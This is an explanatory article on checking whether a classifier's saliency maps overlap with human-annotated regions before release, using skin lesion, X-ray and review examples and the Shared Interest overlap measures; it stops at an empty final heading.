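# Checking a Model's Saliency Against Ground Truth Before Releasing It on Real-World Data

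## What does the check compare, and why is test accuracy not enough?

A saliency method scores how much each feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a review, mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, usually drawn as a heatmap. Some datasets also include a ground truth region for each input, which is the part that people marked as relevant to the correct answer, such as a box around a dog or the outline of a mole. Saliency alignment is how much the salient features and the ground truth region overlap. Measuring this overlap across a dataset gives a developer evidence about whether the model's correct answers rest on the part of the input that should decide them, which test accuracy doesn't measure.

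### A skin lesion classifier

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin lesion photographs that many groups use to train cancer classifiers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, downloaded 2,506 photographs of malignant lesions and 19,298 of benign ones. In 46% of the benign photographs a coloured elliptical patch, used for colour calibration, lies near the lesion. No malignant photograph has one. The group trained VGG16, a standard image network, on a random 80% of the collection and tested it on the remaining 20%. It flagged 90.2% of the malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and cleared 75.0% of the benign ones (its specificity). Results for separate groups of test photographs look quite different. (The two malignant rows cover 361 of the 492 malignant test photographs, because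 the group left out those in which a pasted patch overlapped the lesion.)

| Test photographs | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% |
| The same photographs, patch painted out | 78.8% |
| Benign, without a patch | 53.7% |
| Malignant (361 photographs), no patch | 88.6% |
| The same photographs, patch pasted in | 19.1% |

The 75.0% is an average over one group that the classifier almost never got wrong and another in which it raised a false alarm on nearly half. The patches explain only part of this gap, because the classifier still cleared 78.8% of the photographs that had them after they were painted out. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign. On the same mix of photographs with every patch removed, specificity would be about 65%, so the patches account for roughly ten points of the 75.0%.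 The last row matters more to a patient, because a patch beside a cancer usually made the classifier miss it, and a clinic might photograph a cancer with a calibration chart beside it.

The fault came from the training photographs. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) compared networks with the same architecture, some trained on skin images in which half the benign moles had patches and others on images without patches. When the researchers blended patches into melanoma photographs, a network trained with patches switched to the wrong answer, while networks trained without them ignored the patches. The test was small, with ten melanoma photographs and five patches for each.

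### Why the test set did not catch it

Developers keep part of a collection out of training and use this held-out data for testing. They usually pick it at random, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But random selection also carries coincidences in the collection over to the test set. If patches appear only beside benign lesions in the training photographs, the same will be true in the test photographs, and the rule "patch, therefore benign" will give the right answer for every test photograph with a patch.

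A feature like the patch is called a shortcut, or spurious signal, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also uses "shortcut" for the decision rule built on such a feature, and a later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), builds on that definition. In a toy example from the 2020 paper, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the original images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing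 on more images with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned, because all of them give the same answers.

The rules give different predictions only under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not at the beach. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and made reasonably good predictions from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) note in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that chest X-ray models match radiologists on held-out data from the training hospitals but still often do worse elsewhere, partly because of shortcuts.

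Text classifiers have the same weakness. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

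The direct remedy is to test the model on data from where it will be used, but developers often have little labelled data from there before release. A saliency map gives them further evidence from inputs they already have, because two rules that give the same answers on those inputs can still depend on different pixels.

### What a saliency score means

The number attached to a pixel means something different under each family of methods.

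Gradient methods measure sensitivity to small changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the model's score for a class with respect to each pixel. A large value means a slight change to that pixel would change the class score a lot. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network and needs no boxes or outlines, but it can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

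Perturbation methods hide part of the input and measure how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region's score is the drop in that probability when the square covers it. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face but not the ball changed the top prediction to "tennis ball". Photographs with grey squares are unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop may occur because the altered image looks unusual. For this reason, Nauta and colleagues filled the space under each patch with artificial skin.

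A surrogate method fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single input. The best known is Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME divides an image into blocks of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of blocks, and collects the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. A block's score is its coefficient in the linear model, which is roughly how much the block's presence adds to the prediction for this image. Some behaviour does not fit that form, such as classifying sepia photographs as "retro", because no single block is responsible.

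Path methods add up gradients along a route from a neutral baseline, often a black image, to the actual input. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, takes the straight line from baseline x′ to input x and gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The score is that feature's share of the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, and the shares add up to the whole difference. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the route and 0 along the second. The average is one half, the distance is 2, and x receives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. A different baseline can give different scores.

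Sarpong and Commey (2026) add two groups in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Shapley-value methods divide the output among features by a rule from cooperative game theory, and class activation maps such as Grad-CAM draw a coarse heatmap from a network's internal layers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method relies on assumptions and that methods often disagree about the same prediction. An overlap figure therefore means little unless the developer names the method that produced it.

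### Labels and regions

In the ISIC archive, the label "malignant" describes a whole photograph and comes from tissue examination or expert consensus. The outline of the lesion is a region, a set of pixels that a person or program has traced. A developer can count correct answers with labels alone, but needs the outline as well to see whether the evidence for those answers came from the lesion or the surrounding skin. In text, the region is a set of words. For example, one dataset of beer reviews pairs a numerical score for aroma with marks on the sentences that discuss aroma.

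The term "ground truth" is too strong here, because an outline records where the lesion is, not which pixels a competent judge would need. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that annotations mark a target's location, while a model's evidence is internal and need not coincide with that location. The marked region can be larger than necessary, since a dog's face is enough to identify a dog. It can also leave out useful evidence. People may need to see the ice rink to recognise a black disc as a hockey puck, and cancerous cells can lie outside the pigmented border of a mole. Low overlap is therefore a reason to inspect the photograph, which may show that the model's use of context was sensible.

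### From a few heatmaps to a whole dataset

Researchers had compared saliency with human-drawn boxes before Shared Interest. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the percentage of attribution inside a box as a way to grade attribution methods. Shared Interest, by Angie Boggust and Arvind Satyanarayan at MIT and Benjamin Hoover and Hendrik Strobelt at IBM Research, used the comparison mainly to examine the model. Its first public version was a demonstration at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, which already included a melanoma model. A workshop paper followed at ICML in 2021, and the full paper at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in 2022.

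*Shared Interest*, the full paper by Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), responds to a complaint about how people used saliency maps. Each map explains one prediction, but a test set holds thousands, so analysts either looked through them all or picked a few, which led to "ad hoc or cherry-picked analysis". One researcher who had helped develop a saliency method told the group that their own team had "skimmed through a big file" of reviews in no particular order. Shared Interest gives every input three overlap scores, so that an analyst can sort the whole dataset and start with the suspicious cases. The group's melanoma model was a ResNet50 network with 82.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malignant and on benign photographs). Sorting its predictions revealed correct "benign" predictions that relied on artifacts outside the lesion, and these artifacts occurred only in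 benign photographs.

Sorting helps more when the shortcut is rare. Ten random benign photographs from Nauta and colleagues' collection would almost certainly include at least one with a coloured patch. If only 1% of the benign photographs had contained a patch, a random sample of ten would have included none about 90% of the time.

### The developer and the outside user

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, meaning confidence that it will behave reasonably once deployed. Both developers and outside users may need to decide whether to trust a model. A developer wants to know whether it is ready for a particular use. An outside user, such as a hospital that might buy it, wants to know whether to rely on it and has fewer resources for deciding. In the best-known case study of Shared Interest, a dermatologist took the outside user's role and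 decided against the model.

One advantage of checking before release is access to the training data. Anyone who suspects the coloured patches can count how often they appear with each label. An outside user has only local data, which can mislead. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, describe a user whose hospital's X-rays happen to link a corner marker with pneumonia. An audit that looks only for correlations would conclude that the model relies on the marker even if it does not. In their simulation of this problem, such an audit got the direction of a misleading feature's effect right in 18% of cases, compared with 92% for a method that used the model's internal activations and gradients.

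The developer also has access to those internals. Gradients and integrated gradients require that access, while occlusion and LIME need only the model's outputs. Janizek and colleagues used a method that needs gradients, so they could not apply it to commercial models that users reach only through an interface. They studied an open model with similar behaviour instead.

The developer can also retrain the model. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) penalised their skin lesion network during training for giving importance to coloured patches. On test photographs without patches, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cancers and false alarms) rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of the training photographs and trained again. Pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion then changed 33.5% of predictions, down from 69.5%.

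Despite these advantages, a developer who runs the check has a stake in the result. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that practitioners often overestimate the accuracy of their own models. The developer also chooses the saliency method, the cut-off for what counts as salient and the photographs to include. Each choice can change the result, and the developer has a reason to prefer those that let the model pass.

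## How is the overlap measured and read?

Shared Interest, the method that scores overlap across a whole dataset, treats the annotation and the saliency map as two sets. G is the ground truth set, such as the pixels inside a lesion's outline. S is the salient set, the pixels with saliency scores high enough to count. From these, Boggust and colleagues compute three ratios between 0 and 1:

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

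GTC = |G ∩ S| / |G|

SC = |G ∩ S| / |S|

The bars stand for the number of features in a set, ∩ for the features in both sets and ∪ for the features in at least one. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how similar the two sets are. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the annotated region that is salient, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the salient features inside the region. In machine learning terms, GTC is recall and SC is precision.

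In an example image divided into 100 equal cells, the annotated object fills 40, the saliency method picks out 16, and 12 are in both sets. SC is 12/16, or 0.75, and GTC is 12/40, or 0.30. The union has 40 + 16 − 12 = 44 cells, so IoU is 12/44, or 0.27. Most of the salient cells are on the object, but they cover less than a third of it.

Any two of these scores determine the third, as long as the sets share at least one feature. The size of the union is |G| + |S| − |G ∩ S|, and dividing it by |G ∩ S| gives

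1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1

In the example, 3.33 + 1.33 − 1 = 3.67, and 1/3.67 is 0.27. Neither 1/GTC nor 1/SC can be less than 1, so IoU never exceeds the smaller of GTC and SC. IoU is high only when both are high, but it is low when either is low. Boggust and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams that both have an IoU of 0.5. In one, S lies inside G and fills half of it (SC 1.0, GTC 0.5). In the other, S contains all of G and an equal area outside it (SC 0.5, GTC 1.0).

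### How scores become a set

A few saliency methods return a set of pixels or words directly. Sufficient input subsets (SIS), which the Shared Interest paper applies to beer reviews, looks for a small group of words that is enough by itself for the model to reach a chosen confidence. Most methods instead score every pixel or word, and the analyst has to choose a cut-off.

The analyst must make some choices before measuring the overlap. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so a gradient method produces three scores per pixel, which the analyst must merge into one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to do this, so they tried ten ways and reported the best one for each saliency method. Scores can also be negative when a feature counts against the prediction. Boggust and colleagues took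 absolute values for gradients, but for LIME they kept only segments that supported the prediction.

They used three rules to turn scores into sets. For gradients, they kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's mean, so the size of S can vary between images. For LIME, they kept the five segments with the largest positive effect. For integrated gradients on the beer reviews, they added words in order of score until the model reached its original prediction with 85% confidence. This last rule stops adding words once the model reaches that confidence, so a low GTC is normal and is weak evidence of a fault.

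The cut-off can change the apparent diagnosis. The table below extends the 100-cell example with invented counts for one saliency map. The map's highest scores lie mostly on the object.

| Cells in S | Cells shared with G | SC | GTC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 38 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The same model, with the same map, seems to rely on a small part of the object when S has 8 cells and on the object and its surroundings when S has 80. A stricter cut-off cannot raise GTC, because S loses cells while G stays the same. It raises SC only if the highest scores are concentrated inside G. On vehicle photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, Boggust and colleagues found that stricter cut-offs lowered IoU and GTC and raised SC.

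No single cut-off works everywhere. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) drew boxes around the salient area of radar images. In one example, a cut-off at 45% of the map's maximum gave a good fit, while at 30% the box included too much background and at higher values it covered only part of the object. The best value differed between images. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses Otsu's method, which sets each map's cut-off at the value that best separates high scores from low ones. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) argues that the ideal cut-off depends heavily on the data and the network, so it reports each method's box accuracy at the cut-off that gives the best result. This is reasonable for comparing saliency methods, but a developer who did the same with their own model would be reporting its highest possible score.

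Another option is to make S the same size as G. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) did this before computing IoU in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. If the expert's mask had 500 pixels, they kept the 500 highest-scoring pixels. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does the same for disturbances in electrical signals, so that IoU depends on where the salient points are, not on how many pass the cut-off. But when S and G are the same size, SC and GTC are always equal because they have the same denominator. IoU is then SC / (2 − SC), so all three scores carry the same information, and an analyst can no longer use them to distinguish a map that covers part of the object from one that covers the object and its surroundings.

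Boggust and colleagues advise against fixed-size rules, such as keeping the top 25% of pixels, when the annotated regions vary a lot in size. They also advise comparing scores only when they come from the same saliency method and cut-off rule. Grad-CAM produces smooth, connected areas, which often score higher than the scattered pixels of a plain gradient map.

### The eight patterns

Shared Interest combines the scores with whether the prediction was correct. Each of the four kinds of overlap can occur with a correct or an incorrect prediction, which makes eight patterns. The examples in the table come from Boggust and colleagues, who used LIME on an ImageNet classifier.

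| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Example | What it may signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | High IoU | Nearly the whole box around a trailer truck is salient | The model uses the evidence that people marked |
| Sufficient subset | Correct | High SC, low GTC | Only a tractor's tyre is salient | The annotation includes more than the task needs, or the model relies on too little to work elsewhere |
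| Sufficient context | Correct | Low IoU | A helmet is salient for "snowmobile" | Useful context, a shortcut or a faulty annotation |
| Context dependent | Correct | High GTC, low SC | A streetcar and its tracks are salient | Reasonable use of context, or a link that will not hold elsewhere |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | The label is "moped", the prediction "motor scooter" | An ambiguous or imprecise label |
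| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | Two whippets sit in a shopping cart, and their faces are salient for "whippet" | Reliance on a few features, or a second object inside the region |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | The label is "moped", and a church behind it is salient for "church" | A second object, or reliance on background |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | A truck and the field beside it are salient for "harvester" | Surroundings that pull the model towards another class |

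In these examples, S explains the class the model predicted, while G marks the labeled object. When the prediction is wrong, these can be different objects. The photograph labeled "moped" also contains a church, which the model predicted, but the dataset allowed only one label. A map for "church" should cover the church, so its low overlap with the moped is not evidence that the map is bad.

Calling salient features "sufficient" overstates what the scores show, because a tyre can be salient even if the model couldn't recognise the tractor from the tyre alone. SIS checks this by keeping only the words the model needs to reach its confidence level. Even then, a high SC can hide a problem. A researcher who had worked on SIS used Shared Interest to examine predictions of how reviewers rated a beer's appearance. In some reviews, the word "beautiful" was enough for a correct prediction and lay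 inside the annotated passage, so SC was perfect. The researcher was still concerned, because general praise shouldn't be enough to separate a beer's appearance from its taste or aroma.

The patterns also depend on what counts as "high" and "low". Boggust and colleagues give no cut-offs and recommend choosing them from the distribution of scores, which makes the labels relative. If a developer calls the top quarter of IoU scores high, a quarter of the images will have high IoU however badly the model behaves. Sorting images to find suspicious cases still works, but a statement such as "60% of predictions are human aligned" means little without the cut-offs, and comparing two models requires using the same cut-offs for both.

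The pattern definitions also overlap. The 100-cell example has high SC and low GTC, so a correct prediction would make it a sufficient subset. Its low IoU of 0.27 would also make it sufficient context, although three quarters of the salient cells are on the object. This will happen often, because IoU can't exceed GTC. One solution is to use the low-IoU patterns only for images where SC and GTC are also low.

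### Chance levels and ceilings

If the 16 salient cells in the example were placed at random, each would have a 40% chance of landing on the object, which fills 40% of the image. A random map would therefore get an SC of 0.40 on average. In general, the expected SC of a random map is |G|/N, where N is the total number of features, regardless of the size of S. If the annotated box covered only 5% of the image, an SC of 0.40 would be eight times the chance level.

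The expected GTC is |S|/N by the same reasoning, or 0.16 here. Dividing either score by its chance level gives the same ratio:

N × |G ∩ S| / (|G| × |S|) = 100 × 12 / (40 × 16) ≈ 1.9

The SC of 0.75 is less than twice what random placement would give, so it is weaker than it looked. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) also reports overlap relative to chance, using relative risk, which equals 1 at the chance level, and repeats the calculation for the top 5%, 10% and 15% of pixels. Ratios of this kind favor small objects. Because SC can't exceed 1, the highest possible ratio is 2.5 for an object that fills 40% of the image and 20 for one that fills 5%. It is safer to show the raw score and the chance level side by side.

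Ignoring chance overlap can distort the sorting that Shared Interest is meant to support. If a developer ranks skin photographs by SC, those with large lesions will tend to rank high even when the saliency maps are noise. If malignant lesions in the collection are usually larger than benign ones, the model will appear better aligned on cancers.

Salient pixels also tend to form connected patches. This does not change the expected SC as long as every cell is equally likely to be part of the patch, but the SC varies much more from image to image because the whole patch can land on the object or miss it. One image with an SC well above chance is therefore weak evidence, and the developer needs many images.

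The sizes of the two sets also limit the scores, because the intersection can't be larger than the smaller set. When S is smaller than G, IoU can't exceed |S|/|G|, even if every salient cell lies on the object. In the example this maximum is 16/40, or 0.40, and the IoU of 0.27 is about two thirds of it. A rule requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 would fail every image in which S is less than half the size of G, wherever the salient pixels are.

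Random placement is a weak baseline for photographs, because people usually put the subject near the middle. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews and tested its saliency maps on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. They included three maps made without the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and a drawing of the image's edges. On average, 16.8% of the noise map's total score fell inside the edited region, compared with 21.6% for the blob and 25.2% for the edges. Occlusion, the best saliency method on this measure, reached 28.7%, about 12 percentage points above noise but only 3.5 above the edge drawing.

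The blob did especially well on large regions. Kuturin and colleagues also used average precision, which summarises SC and GTC over all possible cut-offs. On the 58 photographs with small edits, their combined map scored 0.336 and the blob 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, their map scored 0.743 and the blob 0.925, because a very large edit nearly always covers the centre. A developer whose annotated objects are large and central can therefore expect high overlap from almost any map, and can find out how high by scoring a centred blob on the same images.

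### Measures that need no cut-off

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring point in the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) counts a hit if that point lies inside the annotated region and reports hits as a share of all attempts for each object category. *There and Back Again* (2020) allows a 15-pixel tolerance. A map concentrated on a dog's nose counts as a hit, so the measure doesn't penalise a model for using only part of an object. But the score also stays the same if a second, almost equally strong peak lies on a watermark, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for shortcuts.

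Guessing the centre of the image also works well in this game. In Kuturin and colleagues' test, the blob scored a hit on 56% of photographs and the edge drawing on 65%, more than any saliency method that gave a usable map for all 200. Researchers still use the measure in medicine, where a finding may be small and off-centre. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) reported an average hit rate of 0.485 on chest X-rays for a network that classifies small patches separately and averages the results, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a standard network.

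Relevance mass accuracy, which Arras and colleagues introduced, is the sum of the saliency inside the region divided by the sum over the whole map. If the scores in a map add up to 50 and those inside the region add up to 30, the result is 0.60. It works like SC, except that each pixel counts in proportion to its score, and noise again scores the fraction of the image that the region covers. A map can score well without filling the region, whereas IoU gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, even if the model needs only part of it. Arras and colleagues also define rank accuracy, the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. It equals both SC and GTC when S is as large as G.

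Measures that don't use a cut-off still depend on how the map is processed. When Kuturin and colleagues blanked the weak background scores to prepare their map for display, the share of saliency inside the edited region rose from 0.278 to 0.476, but average precision fell from 0.486 to 0.434.

The three Shared Interest scores can distinguish saliency that covers only part of an object from saliency that covers the object and its surroundings, which a single number can't do. Relevance mass accuracy is useful alongside them because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. If its result for an image conflicts with theirs, the cut-off is the likely reason.

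### Four readings of a low score

A low score can come from the model, the saliency method, the annotation or the cut-off.

The model may really have used something outside the region, as with the snowmobile helmet. Developers usually have this explanation in mind, but it is only safe to accept after considering the other three.

The saliency method may misrepresent what the model used, and detecting this takes separate tests. The method may also be too coarse. Grad-CAM, for example, stretches a small grid of scores to the size of the image, so it can't trace a fine outline. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind a human benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Low overlap on a small nodule may therefore reflect the method's resolution. A high score can also mislead.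 Wienholt and colleagues point out that a map can correctly outline fluid around a lung and still be a poor explanation if the model relied on something else.

The annotation may be wrong or incomplete. When the SIS researcher looked at correct predictions with no overlap, they found that some of the reviews had faulty annotations, which they had never noticed in earlier work on the same data.

The cut-off may be too strict or too loose for that image. This is the easiest explanation to test, because the developer can rescore the existing maps at several cut-offs without running the model again.

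### What boxes and outlines leave out

Even a careful annotation limits the scores. A box around an oval object includes four empty corners. The oval fills π/4 of the box, or 79%, so a map that matched the oval exactly would have an SC of 1.0 but an IoU of only 0.79. A fishing rod lying diagonally might fill 5% of its box, and a map that traced the rod perfectly would have an IoU of 0.05. Outlining the object instead of drawing a box avoids this problem. Text annotations can also include irrelevant parts. The marked sentences in the beer dataset contain words such as "the" and "is", which no reader needs to judge an aroma.

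Annotators also disagree about where boundaries lie. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, several radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs on the same chest X-rays. The average IoU between pairs of radiologists was about 0.92, even though these are large structures with familiar borders. A map that matched one radiologist's box perfectly would therefore score about 0.92 on average against a colleague's.

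Machine-made regions have similar problems. Kuturin and colleagues knew which area they had asked each editing tool to change, but the tools also changed pixels elsewhere. For one of the three tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region. Scoring against the requested region would penalize a saliency map for correctly highlighting those pixels.

Even when the location of every object is known, it can be unclear what the ground-truth region should contain. Arras and colleagues worked with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and questions about them. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the region is the sphere. For a question about how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, the region could be the cube alone or the cube and the objects to be counted. The group found no single correct region for complex questions and made several masks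 for each, from narrow to broad. A photograph of a mole raises the same difficulty, since a dermatologist might compare the lesion with the skin around it, and the lesion's outline excludes that skin.

Legitimate use of context lowers the scores because they treat everything outside G as irrelevant, even though the backgrounds of real photographs carry information. Arras and colleagues placed their shapes on a plain grey surface to rule out useful background information, and they warn that localisation scores can mislead on ordinary photographs.

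Suppose the streetcar fills 40 cells, and S contains all of them plus 40 cells of track. GTC is 1.0, and SC and IoU are both 0.5. If those 40 cells of track held a photographer's watermark instead, all three scores would be the same. But tracks will appear with streetcars almost anywhere the model is used, while the watermark may appear only in one photographer's pictures. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to look at what the salient cells contain and know something about where the model will be used.

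## How does a developer run the check on their own model?

A developer needs to know where the model will be used to tell useful context from a shortcut, so the procedure starts with a written description of that use. "Detects skin cancer" is too vague to test against. A better description would be that nurses at two named clinics photograph moles with a dermatoscope (a magnifier with its own light), and the model sorts the photographs into those a dermatologist should see this week and those that can wait. This specifies the patients, the equipment and what happens after each answer, which also makes it clear which mistake is worse.

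### Drawing the sample

The images to score should resemble those the model will be used on and must not have been used to train it. A random sample held out from the training collection meets the second requirement but may differ a lot from the clinic's own photographs. Hospitals differ even in how they point the X-ray beam. In the test images that Chapagai and colleagues used, the beam passed from back to front in 61.6% of the chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, 16.3% of those from Stanford and all of those from two hospitals in Vietnam. A developer who trained a model on the NIH images and planned to release it at Stanford would need to score mostly front-to-back X-rays.

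Images that helped the developer choose between versions of the model don't count as unseen either. Boggust and colleagues scored their melanoma model on a validation set, the kind of data developers normally use for such choices, because the official test set was not public. That did little harm in a demonstration of a new tool, but a developer who did the same before a release would be judging the model on the images that had made it look like the best version.

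The size of the sample limits what the check can show. If a share p of n images has some problem, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

so halving the width takes four times as many images. When p is zero the formula gives an interval of zero width, which can't be right. In that case, the developer can ask which failure rate would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures at all, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 images the answer is about 1%. A clean result on 300 images is therefore compatible with 200 failures a year at a clinic that photographs 20,000 moles.

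The same arithmetic applies to each group. If only 30 of the 300 images come from one of the clinics and none of them fail, the true failure rate there could still be almost 10%. The developer should base the sample size on the smallest group that matters, and may have to collect extra images from rare groups.

### Marking the regions

Someone other than the developer should mark the regions, without seeing the model's predictions or saliency maps. The markers need written instructions for cases that will affect the scores, such as whether to include the skin around a mole. A trial round also helps. The radiologists who marked abnormalities for *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* worked in phases, and between the first two they discussed some of the X-rays they had agreed on least.

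When two people mark the same images independently, their agreement suggests how much overlap a developer can reasonably require of the model. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) scores one group of radiologists' boxes against another group's regions, as if a model had produced the boxes. It also scores copies of those boxes moved to other positions, because a score that a misplaced copy can reach is not evidence that anyone found the abnormality.

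Chapagai and colleagues made a simpler comparison on 520 findings. Radiologists placed their most representative point inside the reference outline for 88.8% of them. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside for 57.5% with one network and 38.1% with another. Both networks did much worse than the radiologists, but the radiologists would also have missed a 95% threshold.

### Choosing a saliency method

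People often choose a saliency method for poor reasons. For *Saliency Cards* (2023), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues interviewed nine people, including machine-learning researchers, a computational biologist and a radiologist. All eight who had used saliency methods had picked them because they were popular in earlier work. The group also reviewed 25 papers that introduced saliency methods and 33 evaluations of them, and identified ten attributes that a user should consider. A saliency card is a short document that describes one method by these ten attributes.

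| Attribute | What the developer should find out |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Does the method give the same map every time for the same image? |
| Hyperparameter dependence | Does the map depend on settings the developer has to choose? |
| Model agnosticism | Can the method work from the model's outputs alone? |
| Computational efficiency | How long will maps for the whole sample take? |
| Semantic directness | Can a clinician understand what a score means? |
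| Input sensitivity | Do the scores track changes to the input that alter the output? |
| Label sensitivity | Does the map change when it explains a different class? |
| Model sensitivity | Does the map change when the model does? |
| Minimality | Does the map leave out features that don't matter? |
| Perceptual correspondence | Do the bright areas match the scores, with no misleading patterns? |

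LIME masks images at random, so two runs on the same photograph can pick out different blocks. The photograph could then be classed as "sufficient subset" on one run and "sufficient context" on the next. The radiologist in the interviews disliked this variation, because a diagnosis can depend on a small area of an image. A developer of saliency methods liked it, because repeated runs might reveal several sets of features that each suffice for the prediction, including spurious ones. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the result still depends on that seed. It is more informative to run the method twice on a few hundred images and count how many change pattern.

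Hyperparameter dependence can do more damage, because a bad setting biases every map in the same way. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, so with the usual black baseline, a black pixel scores zero no matter how much the model relies on it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which black pixels mark a fracture, which the map would then show as unimportant.

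The same problem affects moles, but less severely. If a mole has a brightness of 0.2 and the skin around it 0.8, a black baseline gives the skin four times the score for the same average gradient. SC would then be low even if the model used mole and skin equally. A developer can recompute the maps with a white or blurred baseline, and if the pattern counts change much, the baseline is producing part of the result. Plain gradient maps don't use a baseline, but they can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off.

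Computing time matters when every image needs a saliency map. *Shared Interest* used LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each image, so a sample of 1,000 images would take a million runs of the model. A gradient map needs one backward pass per image. Every efficient method in the *Saliency Cards* survey needed access to the model's internals, which developers have.

The users in the interviews disagreed about what makes a method good. The computational biologist wanted maps with few features, since colleagues had to interpret them by hand. One developer of saliency methods wanted every relevant feature, to avoid missing a spurious correlation. Someone looking for shortcuts has the same concern as that developer and should be wary of a method that shows only the smallest set of features sufficient for the prediction.

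A developer who tries several saliency methods and keeps the one whose maps best match the marked regions may choose the wrong one. Some researchers rate methods this way, but Boggust and colleagues warn that the rating is valid only when the model is known to rely on those regions. If the model uses a shortcut instead, the most accurate method would score badly because its maps would highlight the shortcut.

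### Fixing the cut-offs and the failure rule

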